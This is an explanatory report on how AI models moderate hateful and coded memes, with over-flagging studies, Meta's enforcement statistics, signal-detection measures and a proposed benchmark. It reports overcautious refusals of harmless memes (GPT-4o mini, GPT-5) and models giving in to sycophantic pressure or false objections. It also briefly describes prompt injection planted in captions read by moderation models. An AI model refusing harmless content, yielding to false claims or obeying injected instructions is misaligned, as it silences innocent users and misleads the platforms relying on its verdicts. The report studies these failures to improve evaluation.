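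One prompt format asked for the strongest evidence for and against a statement, with each side equally persuasive. A chatbot that followed this instruction exactly could still miss the highest score because it had not warned the user.

The index also tests chatbots only on content that the ADL considers antisemitic or extremist, so it measures whether they miss hate but not whether they wrongly flag harmless content. A chatbot that warned its users about every picture would do very well. The scores therefore can't show whether Claude recognises hate better than the others or is quicker to warn about anything sensitive. A fairer test would also include harmless images and true explanations.

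### Newer models

Newer models have replaced GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and the ADL warns that its index reflects a single point in time. Anyone who has downloaded a small open model such as Llama-3.1-8B can keep using it, so the weaknesses of these models may last longer.

Anthropic (2026) describes several of Claude's successors and some general tests of how they respond to pressure. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, another AI model looked for eight kinds of misleading behavior, including flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight, including flattery and excessive agreement. The two models were similar on the eighth, evasive or overcautious answers about sensitive political and social subjects.

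MASK, a public benchmark, measures whether pressure from a user or from instructions makes a model assert something it otherwise treats as false. Sonnet 5.5 resisted this pressure less often than Sonnet 5 did, so a newer model can be less sycophantic in ordinary conversations and still give in more often under pressure.

Models have improved most clearly at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for a model in outside content such as a web page or email. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 83.2 percent of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5, but in only 7.1 percent against Haiku 5.5. Models used for moderation face this risk because a poster could put instructions in the captions and replies they read for context. Innocent explanations are harder to defend against. A moderator can safely ignore a poster's instructions, but has to consider a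 claim about the meme because it might be true.

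## When models flag real humor as hate

A model can flag a harmless joke as hateful even when nobody has argued that it is. This over-flagging has at least four causes, which need different remedies.

### Why models flag harmless posts

A model may flag harmless text as hateful because it contains a sensitive word or the name of a group. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news headline, "vandals target black women Maryland home". The headline reports a crime and attacks nobody, but it puts the name of a protected group next to the word "target".

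A model may also react to the picture or the text before analyzing them together. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, found that GPT-4o mini refused to process a meme with a picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing, although both the picture and the words were harmless.

Models sometimes misidentify the target of a joke. Forster, Gouveia and colleagues (2026), five postgraduate students at Sciences Po in Paris, compared their own labels for social media posts with those of two chatbots. One post ridiculed "nazi wannabes" who complain about Israel but don't want Jews in their own country either. Grok labelled it hate speech against Jews. Human moderators can make this mistake too, as Facebook's did with the "Two Buttons" meme.

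Finally, a model may not recognise how members of a group talk among themselves. In another post from the Sciences Po project, somebody taking out their knotless braids, a hairstyle associated with Black women, swore at the task, called it "ghetto" and said they quit. The students read the post as self-deprecating humour by a Black person, but both chatbots labelled it offensive.

A platform could fix some of these problems by changing its software, for example by removing a filter that checks the picture separately. A more capable model might also be better at identifying who is being mocked. But a short anonymous post doesn't show whether the writer belongs to the group, so in-group humor may remain hard to classify even with better models.

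### Sensitive topics in older and newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on three collections of texts, some of which contained indirect hate. They looked for over-flagging by comparing recall (the share of hateful texts that a model flags) with precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful). Higher recall than precision means that a model flagged more harmless texts than it missed hateful ones. On two of the collections, Llama 2 and Mixtral mostly had higher recall than precision. Mixtral's gap on one collection was between 20 and 50 percentage points, depending on how the researchers worded the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more balanced and leaned slightly towards missing hate.

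The imbalance largely disappeared on the third collection, ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues explain that its harmless texts either mention a group in a neutral setting, such as Muslim migration in the nineteenth century, or discuss something sensitive without naming a group. The models apparently had trouble when a text both named a group and discussed something sensitive, as the headline about vandals does. The explanation is plausible, but the collections differ in other ways. Changing only the group's name in the same headline would be a better test.

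The models' confidence also stayed in much the same range for easy and difficult texts, so a platform that had a person review only the uncertain verdicts would have missed many errors.

These three models are now obsolete, but newer ones still flag too much harmless text. In the study of false objections described earlier, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 23 percent of the harmless texts in the Implicit Hate Corpus and 10 percent of those in the Social Bias Inference Corpus before anyone objected. Zhang and colleagues had used the same two collections, though not necessarily the same texts.

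In a test described by the Annenberg School for Communication, researchers Fasching and Lelkes generated 1.3 million sentences, including some that used a slur to praise a group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation tool from the French company Mistral treated the slur as harmful anyway, while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. It isn't obvious which approach is right, because a slur may still insult the people it is used to praise.

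The best recent figures for memes come from *Harm or Humor*, in which GPT-5.2 flagged about 14 percent of the safe English memes and Gemini 3 Pro about 2 percent. But Sharshar and colleagues defined harm broadly enough that the safe memes should exclude jokes that ridicule racists, so the benchmark can't show how often models wrongly flag such jokes.

### Pictures and words that GPT-4o mini refused to process

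Selvanayagam and Kurti gave 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset to GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI made the default model for free ChatGPT users in July 2024. They asked it to describe the picture and the text, explain how the two worked together, and give a verdict. Of the 487 usable responses, 144 (30 percent) were refusals.

To find out why, the researchers resent the picture from each refused meme without its text, along with a neutral request to analyse it. They attributed the original refusal to the picture if the model refused again, and to the text if it answered. Each accounted for 72 refusals. Selvanayagam and Kurti concluded that separate safety filters for images and text were stopping memes before the model could consider the two together.

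Some of the blocked pictures showed Hitler, but others were harmless. Besides DiCaprio, the harmless ones included a man in a suit, a Pride parade, a group of Ethiopian Jews and the television adventurer Bear Grylls, whose picture is a popular meme format. One meme blocked for its text was about the "evolution" of Indians after 15 August 1947, the date of India's independence, and the dataset labels it harmless.

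The published error counts treat every refusal as a verdict of "hateful". Counted this way, GPT-4o mini flagged 113 of the 125 hateful memes and 104 of the 362 harmless ones. Even if all 113 flags on hateful memes were refusals, the remaining 31 of the model's 144 refusals must have been for harmless memes. The true number is probably higher.

The evidence for two separate filters is weaker. The researchers never sent the text alone, so some of the refusals they attributed to text might have been caused by the combination of text and picture. They also sent each picture only once, and a model may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. All the blocked pictures they describe show people, so a rule against identifying people in photographs could have caused some refusals that had nothing to do with hate.

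When GPT-4o mini did give a verdict, it sometimes misread the joke. It understood that one meme was satire about "white guilt" but flagged it for belittling accountability, a mistake that removing a filter wouldn't fix.

Selvanayagam and Kurti tested only one model, and how often later models refuse harmless memes seems to depend on the model and the test. GPT-5 refused to judge 22 percent of the posts in the H-VLI benchmark described earlier, including many whose image and text look toxic separately but are harmless together. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have had much less trouble with harmless memes. Sharshar and colleagues counted its blocked responses as verdicts of "harmful", so its filters can't have blocked more than about 2 percent of the safe English memes.

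### Jokes that people and chatbots labelled differently

Forster and colleagues took 500 text posts from HateXplain, a collection from Twitter and the far-right network Gab. Two of the five students labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech without seeing the other's label. Grok and Claude then labelled the same posts. Grok labelled 237 as hate speech and 62 as normal, while Claude labelled 173 as hate speech and 213 as normal.

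The students agreed with each other on 349 posts and considered only 20 of these hate speech. Each chatbot called some of the 349 posts hate speech, and the table shows how the students labelled those posts, in percent. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Chatbot | Students: hate speech | Students: offensive | Students: normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 11 | 73 | 16 |
| Claude | 12 | 81 | 7 |

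Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Mistaking an offensive post for a hateful one still matters, because a platform that bans hate but allows crude jokes would wrongly remove it. Calling an ordinary joke hate speech is a worse mistake, but it seems to have been less common.

Humor was one of the main sources of disagreement. *Qualitative analysis*, a chapter of the project, describes a post whose writer says a colleague compared them to a "subway surfer" and refers to the colleague with a slur for Black people. Both students read the post as friendly slang between Black people, while the chatbots labelled it offensive. The students could have been wrong, since they inferred the writer's race from the way the post was written.

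Their labels are an unreliable standard for other reasons too. Most of the five are not native English speakers, and pairs of them agreed on only about half of the posts that either had labelled hate speech. They also used a narrow definition of hate speech that emphasised incitement. Two of them labelled one post normal although it contained slurs for Jews and Hispanic people, which could make it hateful under Meta's rules. According to the chapter, they may have missed the slurs.

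The crowdworkers who originally labelled the collection were much closer to the chatbots than the students were. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, another chapter, the crowdworkers labelled 28.3 percent of 339 posts as hate speech, while the students labelled only 5.6 percent of the same posts that way. The chatbots' instructions didn't define hate speech. The comparison shows that Grok and Claude applied a broader standard than five students in Paris did, but not that all the extra flags were mistakes. The individual jokes are better evidence because readers can judge them for themselves.

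### Reclaimed language

Some of the posts the students labelled normal contain reclaimed slurs. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which classifiers and language models disproportionately flagged LGBTQ people's own use of such words. The paper also supplied the posts for a larger test.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared four general language models, four systems built for moderation and the older Perspective API on 300 posts, each containing a slur for Black people, a slur for gay men or a sexist insult. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, and a majority judged about 59 percent of the uses to be reclaimed.

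No system agreed reliably with these judgements. Agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system did worse than chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the derogatory ones, so it was in effect detecting the slurs. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, which may partly explain this.

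Chance and Chang then gave the systems explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, which helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse. They also told ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language did not break the rules. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 45 to 64. The model's estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by an average of 13 percentage points for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 6 points for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang regard this as a general loosening rather than better judgement. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the instruction may have helped the model a little in distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory use.

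The annotators also had an advantage because they assumed that the writer belonged to the group, while the models' basic instructions only defined the task. This difference, rather than poor judgement, may explain some of the disagreement. Newer models have since replaced the general models in the test.

Knowing who is speaking does seem to help. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* describes experiments in which models were given a written policy and judged simulated social media posts that varied in the slur, the user's demographic group and other details. The larger models' judgements came close to those of 1,854 people, though some bias about words and groups remained, especially in smaller models. But the researchers decided which group each simulated user belonged to, while a hostile poster on a real platform can claim to belong to any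 group.

### Why Meta loosened its enforcement

A platform worried about over-flagging can remove less content, as Meta decided to do in January 2025. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* that Meta promised "more speech and fewer mistakes" and said its moderation had gone "too far" and removed too much harmless content.

Meta loosened its rules and also changed how it looked for violations. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, its automated systems would now search mainly for severe violations such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For most other material, including much hateful conduct, Meta would rely on user reports, which work poorly for coded memes.

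In July 2026, Meta's policy director Benjamin Good told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism that Jewish users had complained that Meta had removed posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism after the attacks of 7 October 2023. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation made mistakes and pointed to reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ content. Neither account shows how common wrongful removals were, but both suggest that over-flagging affected people the rules were supposed to protect.

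### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

In August 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* announced that the company had reduced its enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. But Facebook was also taking action on far fewer hateful items. The Jerusalem Post reports that the number fell 79 percent, from 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. When the commission asked Good for a plausible explanation, he said he did not know.

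If 10 percent of the removals had been wrong in both periods, the number of mistakes would have fallen from 580,000 to 120,000, also by 79 percent, without any improvement in judgement. A large fall in mistakes is therefore weak evidence of better moderation, and SMEX, a digital rights organisation, makes the same objection to Meta's figures. This example doesn't prove that Meta's judgement stayed the same, because the real figures cover different countries and kinds of content.

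Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a more useful measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. By mid-2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave averages of about 91 and 92 percent.

The increase on Instagram may reflect better judgement, but precision also rises if a platform leaves difficult cases alone. Meta first published these global figures after the policy change, so they can't be compared with the period before it. They also combine all kinds of violations, so precision on hateful memes could be much lower. Complaints have continued too. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that appeals were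 often handled by AI as well.

Meta measures the other error by estimating prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. A spokesman quoted in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) said the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025." If so, the large fall in removals did not lead people to see more content that Meta considers hateful.

That is some evidence in Meta's favour, but Meta also changed its rules. A post that it stopped classing as hateful in January 2025 no longer counts towards prevalence, however many people see it. The figures also depend on who labels the samples. In late 2025 Meta attributed apparent increases in some other categories to changes in reviewer training and workflow. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta added that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If the people or models labelling a sample miss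 a coded meme, it counts as harmless, so steady prevalence is weak evidence about the amount of coded hate.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared abusive comments aimed at American lawmakers before and after Meta's moderation change. It found that threats and hate speech had increased about fourfold, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. But Meta also began showing people more political content, which the researchers name as a contributing factor. If that led more people to read politicians' posts, abusive comments would probably have increased even without the moderation change.

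### The Nexus Project's new Instagram accounts

In November 2026 the Nexus Project, a group that researches antisemitism, described what Instagram recommended to new accounts. One account followed only Instagram's official account. When the researchers searched for "synagogue", the first result was an AI-generated video that made Jews appear to worship the Antichrist. They watched some of the suggested videos, and in less than an hour nearly the whole feed was antisemitic. When they reported videos, Instagram quickly replied that the videos did not break its rules.

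The Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026) also found antisemitism in meme accounts aimed at teenagers and young adults. Some creators used codes such as 271K, while others kept their posts vague and let commenters supply the meaning. Harrison Dupré repeated several of the searches and got similar results, so the findings don't depend on a single account.

The test is good evidence that Instagram can quickly fill a new user's feed with antisemitic videos. It is weaker evidence that Instagram recommends them to people who never looked for them, because the researchers searched for a Jewish subject and then watched antisemitic videos, and their choice of what to watch may have shaped the feed.

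The Nexus Project blames the January 2025 changes, saying Meta ended almost all proactive removal of bigotry and stopped demoting posts that its systems suspected of breaking the rules. Those changes could well have made such a feed more likely, but the researchers have no comparable test from before 2025. The report also says AI has made antisemitic videos cheaper to produce, which could have increased their number even under the old policy.

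Meta disputed the report and repeated that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not changed. Meta and the report could both be right about what they measured, because prevalence doesn't show how hateful posts are spread among users. If 1 in 5,000 views on Instagram is of a hateful post, every user might see one occasionally, or 1 user in 5,000 might see almost nothing else.

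## How to measure both errors together

Suppose 1 percent of the memes a platform receives are hateful. A program that labels every meme harmless is right 99 percent of the time but catches no hate. Another program catches 90 percent of the hateful memes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, so it is right 95 percent of the time. A platform that compared the two by accuracy would choose the program that catches no hate.

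Recall can mislead too. The second program flags 9,000 of the 10,000 hateful memes, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so only 15 percent of its flags are right. In a test where half the memes were hateful, 95 percent of its flags would be right. Precision depends on how common hateful memes are, so a platform can't assume that the precision measured in a balanced test will hold for its own posts.

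### Discrimination and the threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how ready the judge is to report one of them. It starts with the hit rate, H, which is the share of hateful memes that a model flags (also called recall), and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of harmless memes that it flags.

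The theory treats the model as if it gave every meme a score and flagged those above a threshold. The scores of hateful memes form one bell curve, and the scores of harmless memes form another with the same spread but a lower centre. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′, called discrimination, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 if the model flags hateful and harmless memes equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive if the model is biased towards not flagging memes and negative if it is biased towards flagging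 them.

For the program above, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18. If the platform raises the threshold until the program flags only 1 percent of harmless memes, and d′ stays at 2.93, H falls to 73 percent and c rises to 0.86. Wrong flags drop from 49,500 to 9,900, but the program is no better at telling hateful memes from harmless ones.

Real scores don't fit these curves exactly, so d′ can change somewhat when only the threshold moves. The formulas also fail if a model flags none of the harmless memes, because z(0) is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of memes, so 0 out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101.

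Many studies publish accuracy and recall but not F. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of hateful Arabic memes, uses macro-F1 as its main measure and adds accuracy and recall. If a study gives H and the share of items that are hateful, π, readers can calculate the missing rate:

F = 1 − (accuracy − πH) / (1 − π)

### When every flagged poster offers an explanation

Now suppose everyone whose meme the program flagged offers an innocent explanation. The program accepts 80 percent of the true explanations and 60 percent of the false ones, and restores those memes. Wrong flags fall from 49,500 to 9,900. But the program also restores 5,400 of the 9,000 hateful memes it had caught, so recall falls from 90 to 36 percent.

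| Rule | Hateful memes caught (H) | Harmless memes flagged (F) | Flags that are right | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | 90% | 5% | 15% | 95.0% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Accept explanations as above | 36% | 1% | 27% | 98.4% | 1.97 | 1.34 |
| Ignore explanations, raise the threshold | 73% | 1% | 42% | 98.7% | 2.93 | 0.86 |

Accuracy and precision improve when the program accepts explanations, but it then misses most of the hate. Ignoring the explanations and raising the threshold would have worked much better, removing just as many wrong flags while catching twice as much hate. The program accepts true explanations more often than false ones, so its acceptance is weak evidence that a meme is innocent, yet it overrides the first verdict however strong the case against the meme was. To do better than the higher threshold while still accepting 80 percent of true explanations,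 the program would have to accept fewer than about 19 percent of false ones.

Compared with the first verdict, raising the threshold prevents 39,600 wrong flags but misses about 1,740 more hateful memes. The first verdict is therefore better only if missing a hateful meme is at least 23 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. People can reasonably disagree about that ratio, but accepting explanations at these rates is worse than raising the threshold whatever the ratio is.

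The acceptance rates are invented, but Meta does receive explanations on this scale. According to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* (2024), users made more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024. Eight in ten of these users chose to add context, and one in three of those selected "it was a joke", which comes to nearly 1.9 million claims of joking in a month.

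### Instructions that move only the threshold

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured d′ and c in a related task, deciding which requests to refuse. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests with eight kinds of standing instructions, such as to answer directly or to refuse anything harmful. Each kind came in a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with guidance for doubtful cases. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

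Going from the vague instructions to the most detailed ones lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. With these average values, a model's refusals would rise from 75 to 80 percent of unsafe requests and from 4.6 to 5.8 percent of safe ones. The kind of instruction slightly affected d′, which was 2.46 with instructions to answer and 2.25 with instructions to rely on evidence.

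These results concern refusals rather than memes, and the three strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, judged only 28 to 30 requests each. Still, a platform that rewrites its hate policy and sees its model catch more hate should check whether the model also flags more jokes. In the Arabic test described earlier, GPT-4o mini missed fewer hateful memes when its instructions were in Arabic instead of English, but it also flagged more harmless ones, and its d′ fell from 1.85 to 1.30.

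### How rare hate is on a real platform

The 1 percent in the example is realistic. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew random samples totalling 240,000 tweets from those posted on 21 September 2022 in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet. On average 0.7 percent were hateful, ranging from 0.2 percent in Kenya to 1.7 percent in India. In every language and country, tweets that were offensive but not hateful were at least 2.5 times as common as hateful ones.

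Tonneau and colleagues then tested hate speech detectors on these tweets. They measured average precision, which is a detector's precision averaged over its possible levels of recall. The detectors scored 9.4 percent on the random tweets, 40 percent on older research datasets and 87.2 percent on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. The researchers conclude that research datasets greatly overestimate how well detectors work in practice.

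Part of the drop, however, occurs because average precision depends on how common hate is, and hate is much rarer in the tweets than in HateCheck. A program that assigned scores at random would get about 0.7 percent on the tweets but about 69 percent on HateCheck, where about 69 percent of the sentences are hateful. The low score does show that a platform couldn't safely delete tweets based on these detectors alone. It doesn't show how much of the drop occurs because the detectors are worse at telling hateful tweets from other tweets, which d′ would have measured separately. The detectors also date from 2024 or earlier.

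In each sample, about a third of the 50 tweets that the best detectors scored as most hateful were offensive but not hateful. Other false alarms came from people who quoted hate speech to object to it. A test that contains only hateful memes and bland ones would miss both problems.

### When annotators disagree

H and F are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. All three annotators agreed on 93.4 percent of the tweets in *HateDay*, but high agreement is less impressive when hate is rare, because two people who each labelled a random 1 percent of tweets hateful would agree 98 percent of the time. Researchers therefore usually correct agreement for chance.

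Even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort a measurement. If annotators wrongly labelled 1 percent of the harmless memes in the opening example as hateful, they would add 9,900 false cases to the 10,000 real ones. A model that judged every meme perfectly would then appear to have a recall of about 50 percent.

People sometimes disagree about a post without anyone having made an error. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) studied labels for 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a German state election. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.81 on whether a post was political but only 0.48 on whether it was intolerant.

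Ruiz and colleagues scored models in the usual way on the questions where agreement was at least 0.667. For the other questions, they compared the models' answers with the full distribution of human answers. If three of five annotators call a post intolerant, the best answer is a probability of 60 percent. One measure of the error is the Brier score, the average of (p − q)², where p is the model's probability and q is the share of annotators who said yes. In this example, a model that gives a probability of 100 percent gets 0.16, and one that gives 60 percent gets 0.

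On the question about intolerance, a medium-sized version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.17 and the largest version scored 0.31 (lower is better), so larger models aren't necessarily better at recognising when people would disagree. Ruiz and colleagues sorted whole questions rather than individual posts, so a post that everyone considered intolerant still counted as part of a disputed question. A benchmark for coded memes could classify each meme separately and keep the disputed ones that H-VLI discarded.

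A score that rewards matching the annotators can also be misleading for coded memes. If two of five annotators recognise a code and the other three have never heard of it, 40 percent is the wrong answer. The annotators should first learn what the code means, and only the disagreement that remains should count as a difference of opinion.

### Rude tone and intolerant content

Annotators may also disagree because a single label covers both tone and content. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset for each separately. A meme is uncivil if its tone is rude, disrespectful or dismissive, and intolerant if its content threatens democracy and pluralism, for example through prejudice, calls for violence or stereotypes that disqualify a group.

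| | Tolerant content | Intolerant content |
|---|---|---|
| Civil tone | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil tone | 13% | 31% |

A model that reacts mainly to rudeness will tend to flag the 13 percent of memes that are crude but attack no group, and to miss the 6 percent that are intolerant in polite language. Coded memes often fall in the 6 percent, because a code lets people express hatred without rude words.

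The dataset's original "hateful" label depended mostly on a meme's content. It matched the intolerance label for 89 percent of the memes and the incivility label for 80 percent. But only 35 percent of the memes showing political intolerance, such as calls to eliminate political opponents, were labeled "hateful". That isn't necessarily a mistake, because political opinion is not on Meta's list of protected characteristics. It does make a model's score on this dataset a poor measure of how the model handles political extremism.

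Two experts agreed well on both labels (0.77 and 0.78, corrected for chance), but a trained non-expert agreed with them much less (around 0.4). A majority vote of the three decided each label, so the experts' shared view usually prevailed.

Herrmann and colleagues trained two small open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, on either the old label or the new ones, and compared them with GPT-5.1, which they did not train. In the table, d′ and c are calculated from the published error rates.

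| Model and task | Caught (H) | Wrongly flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, hateful | 83% | 22% | 1.73 | −0.09 |
| LLaVA, hateful | 25% | 1% | 1.65 | 1.50 |
| LLaVA, intolerant | 48% | 9% | 1.29 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, hateful | 42% | 4% | 1.55 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, intolerant | 64% | 9% | 1.70 | 0.49 |

With the new labels, both open models missed much less, and the gap between each model's two error rates narrowed. Herrmann and colleagues present this as a benefit of better labels. In signal detection terms, most of the change was a lower threshold for flagging a meme. Qwen's ability to tell the two classes of meme apart rose slightly, and LLaVA's fell. The comparison is imperfect because the models had to detect intolerance in one case and hatefulness in the other.

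GPT-5.1 caught more than three times as many hateful memes as LLaVA, yet their discrimination was similar. Much of the difference between them was therefore in how readily they flagged a meme. (LLaVA's published false-alarm rate is rounded to 1 percent, so its d′ could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 1.9.)

Training Qwen on both kinds of label at once gives stronger evidence for the new ones. Its accuracy on hatefulness rose from 77 to 82 percent, slightly above GPT-5.1's 80 percent.

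### A proposed test with four conditions

None of the studies described so far shows whether a model can tell a true explanation of a meme from a false one. The test proposed below is meant to measure this. It would use matched pairs of memes, one hateful and the other harmless but as similar as possible. For example, the same juice box might appear in a meme about ritual murder and in one about school lunches. The model would judge each meme in four conditions, starting afresh each time.

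| Condition | Hateful meme | Harmless meme |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The meme alone | The meme alone |
| True explanation | A user who reported it explains the code correctly | The poster explains the joke correctly |
| False explanation | The poster offers an innocent gloss | A user who reported it claims it is coded hate |
| Checkable context | The innocent gloss, plus the thread and the account's earlier posts | The innocent gloss, plus the thread and the account's earlier posts |

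Researchers would calculate H and F from the verdicts on the memes alone, then again from the verdicts on memes with an innocent explanation. If c rises and d′ stays the same, the model flags less when given any explanation, whatever its content. If d′ rises, the model is using the explanation's information about the particular meme. If d′ falls, as in the example of the million memes, the platform would be better off ignoring the explanations. Adding the checkable context should raise d′ further. Researchers should include some context that contains nothing useful, as would often happen on a real platform.

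Researchers should count verdicts that change from hateful to harmless and from harmless to hateful, and count corrections separately from new mistakes. If explanations lead a model to correct 50 verdicts and spoil 50 others, its accuracy stays the same, which hides the new mistakes. The test should also include reports from other users because, in the study of whitewashing and smearing, most models were more easily swayed by false accusations than by false excuses.

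The wording of the objections also needs care. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined *SycEval*, which tests whether models change their answers in mathematics and medicine when a user objects. Some of its objections named the user's preferred answer, and others only expressed doubt. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. This difference in wording had distorted *SycEval*'s comparison between objections made before and after the model answered. When the wording was consistent in whether it named an answer, the result reversed in three of five tests.

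Even moving the instruction on how to format the answer from the objection to the original question made one small model abandon its right answers 19 percentage points more often and another 8 points less often. In the proposed test, true and false explanations should therefore have the same length, tone and degree of certainty. Ideally, the poster's explanation would be worded identically for both memes in a pair, so that only the picture or the context could show whether it was true.

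Gupta and colleagues also asked each question 20 times. A model that gives in to an objection on a fifth of its attempts still stands firm on most of them, so a test that recorded only its most likely answer would suggest that it never gives in.

Some of the codes should be new to the model. Researchers could use codes that watchdogs first published after the model's training ended, and keep part of the test private so that later models don't learn it. The harmless memes should include odd details with no hidden meaning, because a model could otherwise do well on new codes by flagging every unfamiliar emoji.

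Matched pairs can't show how many wrong flags a platform would produce. If a model wrongly flags 4 of 400 harmless memes, the true rate could be from about 0.3 to 2.5 percent. Among 990,000 harmless memes, that would mean roughly 3,000 to 25,000 wrong flags. The test would need a second part, with many thousands of memes drawn at random from a real platform.

### What existing benchmarks supply

The Hateful Memes dataset includes near-copies, called benign confounders, and H-VLI has separate labels for the image, the text and their combination. The study of whitewashing and smearing includes false objections, but only for text. FETCH has a method for holding out known codes.

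The 2026 functional tests by Bhaskar and colleagues come closest to the matched pairs. A functional test checks one ability at a time. In their benchmark, FBHM, the versions of each meme differ only in the group mentioned, so researchers can see whether a model protects some groups better than others. A third of the memes are harmless, and these include counterspeech (speech that opposes hate) and ironic praise.

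In an error analysis, Qwen3-VL, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini all tended to flag the counterspeech, because it puts words associated with hate next to the name of a group. Bhaskar and colleagues consider this the most serious kind of over-flagging for fairness, because it penalises people defending the group.

The results again show why accuracy is a poor guide. Pixtral, an open model from Mistral, classified 65 percent of the memes correctly, compared with 58 percent for GPT-5 mini. But two thirds of the memes are hateful, so a program that labeled every meme hateful would score 67 percent. Such a program would have a macro-F1 of 40, close to Pixtral's 41.5, which suggests that Pixtral labeled nearly every meme hateful. GPT-5 mini had a higher macro-F1, 50.2, despite its lower accuracy.

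FBHM is in English and stays fixed while memes change. It also lacks posters' explanations, threads and account histories. These are the main parts of the proposed test that someone would have to build from scratch, and the hardest to collect, because a true explanation is useful only if researchers can establish that it is true. Posts by known satirists and convicted propagandists would be a start, though both are easier to judge than the average stranger's meme.

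### Evidence, warnings and human review

The table uses the million-meme example to compare remedies, adding two rules to the ones above. Under the first, the program restores a meme only if the poster can point to a checkable fact, such as an earlier post criticising the code. As in the earlier appeals example, 30 percent of innocent posters and 3 percent of hateful ones can do this. Under the second, a person reviews every flagged meme and upholds 85 percent of the correct flags and 10 percent of the wrong ones. All these rates are invented.

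| Remedy | Hateful memes caught | Harmless memes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 90% | 49,500 | 2.93 |
| Accept most explanations | 36% | 9,900 | 1.97 |
| Require a checkable fact | 87% | 34,650 | 2.95 |
| Human review of every flag | 77% | 4,950 | 3.30 |

Asking for evidence lowers recall only slightly, but it helps only the minority of innocent posters who have evidence. For this program, it is barely better than raising the threshold slightly. The advantage is larger when the model is poor at telling hateful memes from innocent ones, as many models are with coded memes. With GPT-5.1's error rates on the Hateful Memes dataset, requiring a checkable fact would leave recall at about 81 percent, compared with 76 percent for a higher threshold with the same false-alarm rate.

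Human review does best in this example, but people would have to look at 58,500 memes for every million posted. At 150 an hour, that would take 390 hours, and longer if reviewers also read threads and account histories. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that catching 80 percent of hateful tweets in eight languages with AI detection and human reviewers would cost 2.8 to 16.6 percent of revenue, depending on how fast the reviewers work and whether one or three of them see each tweet.

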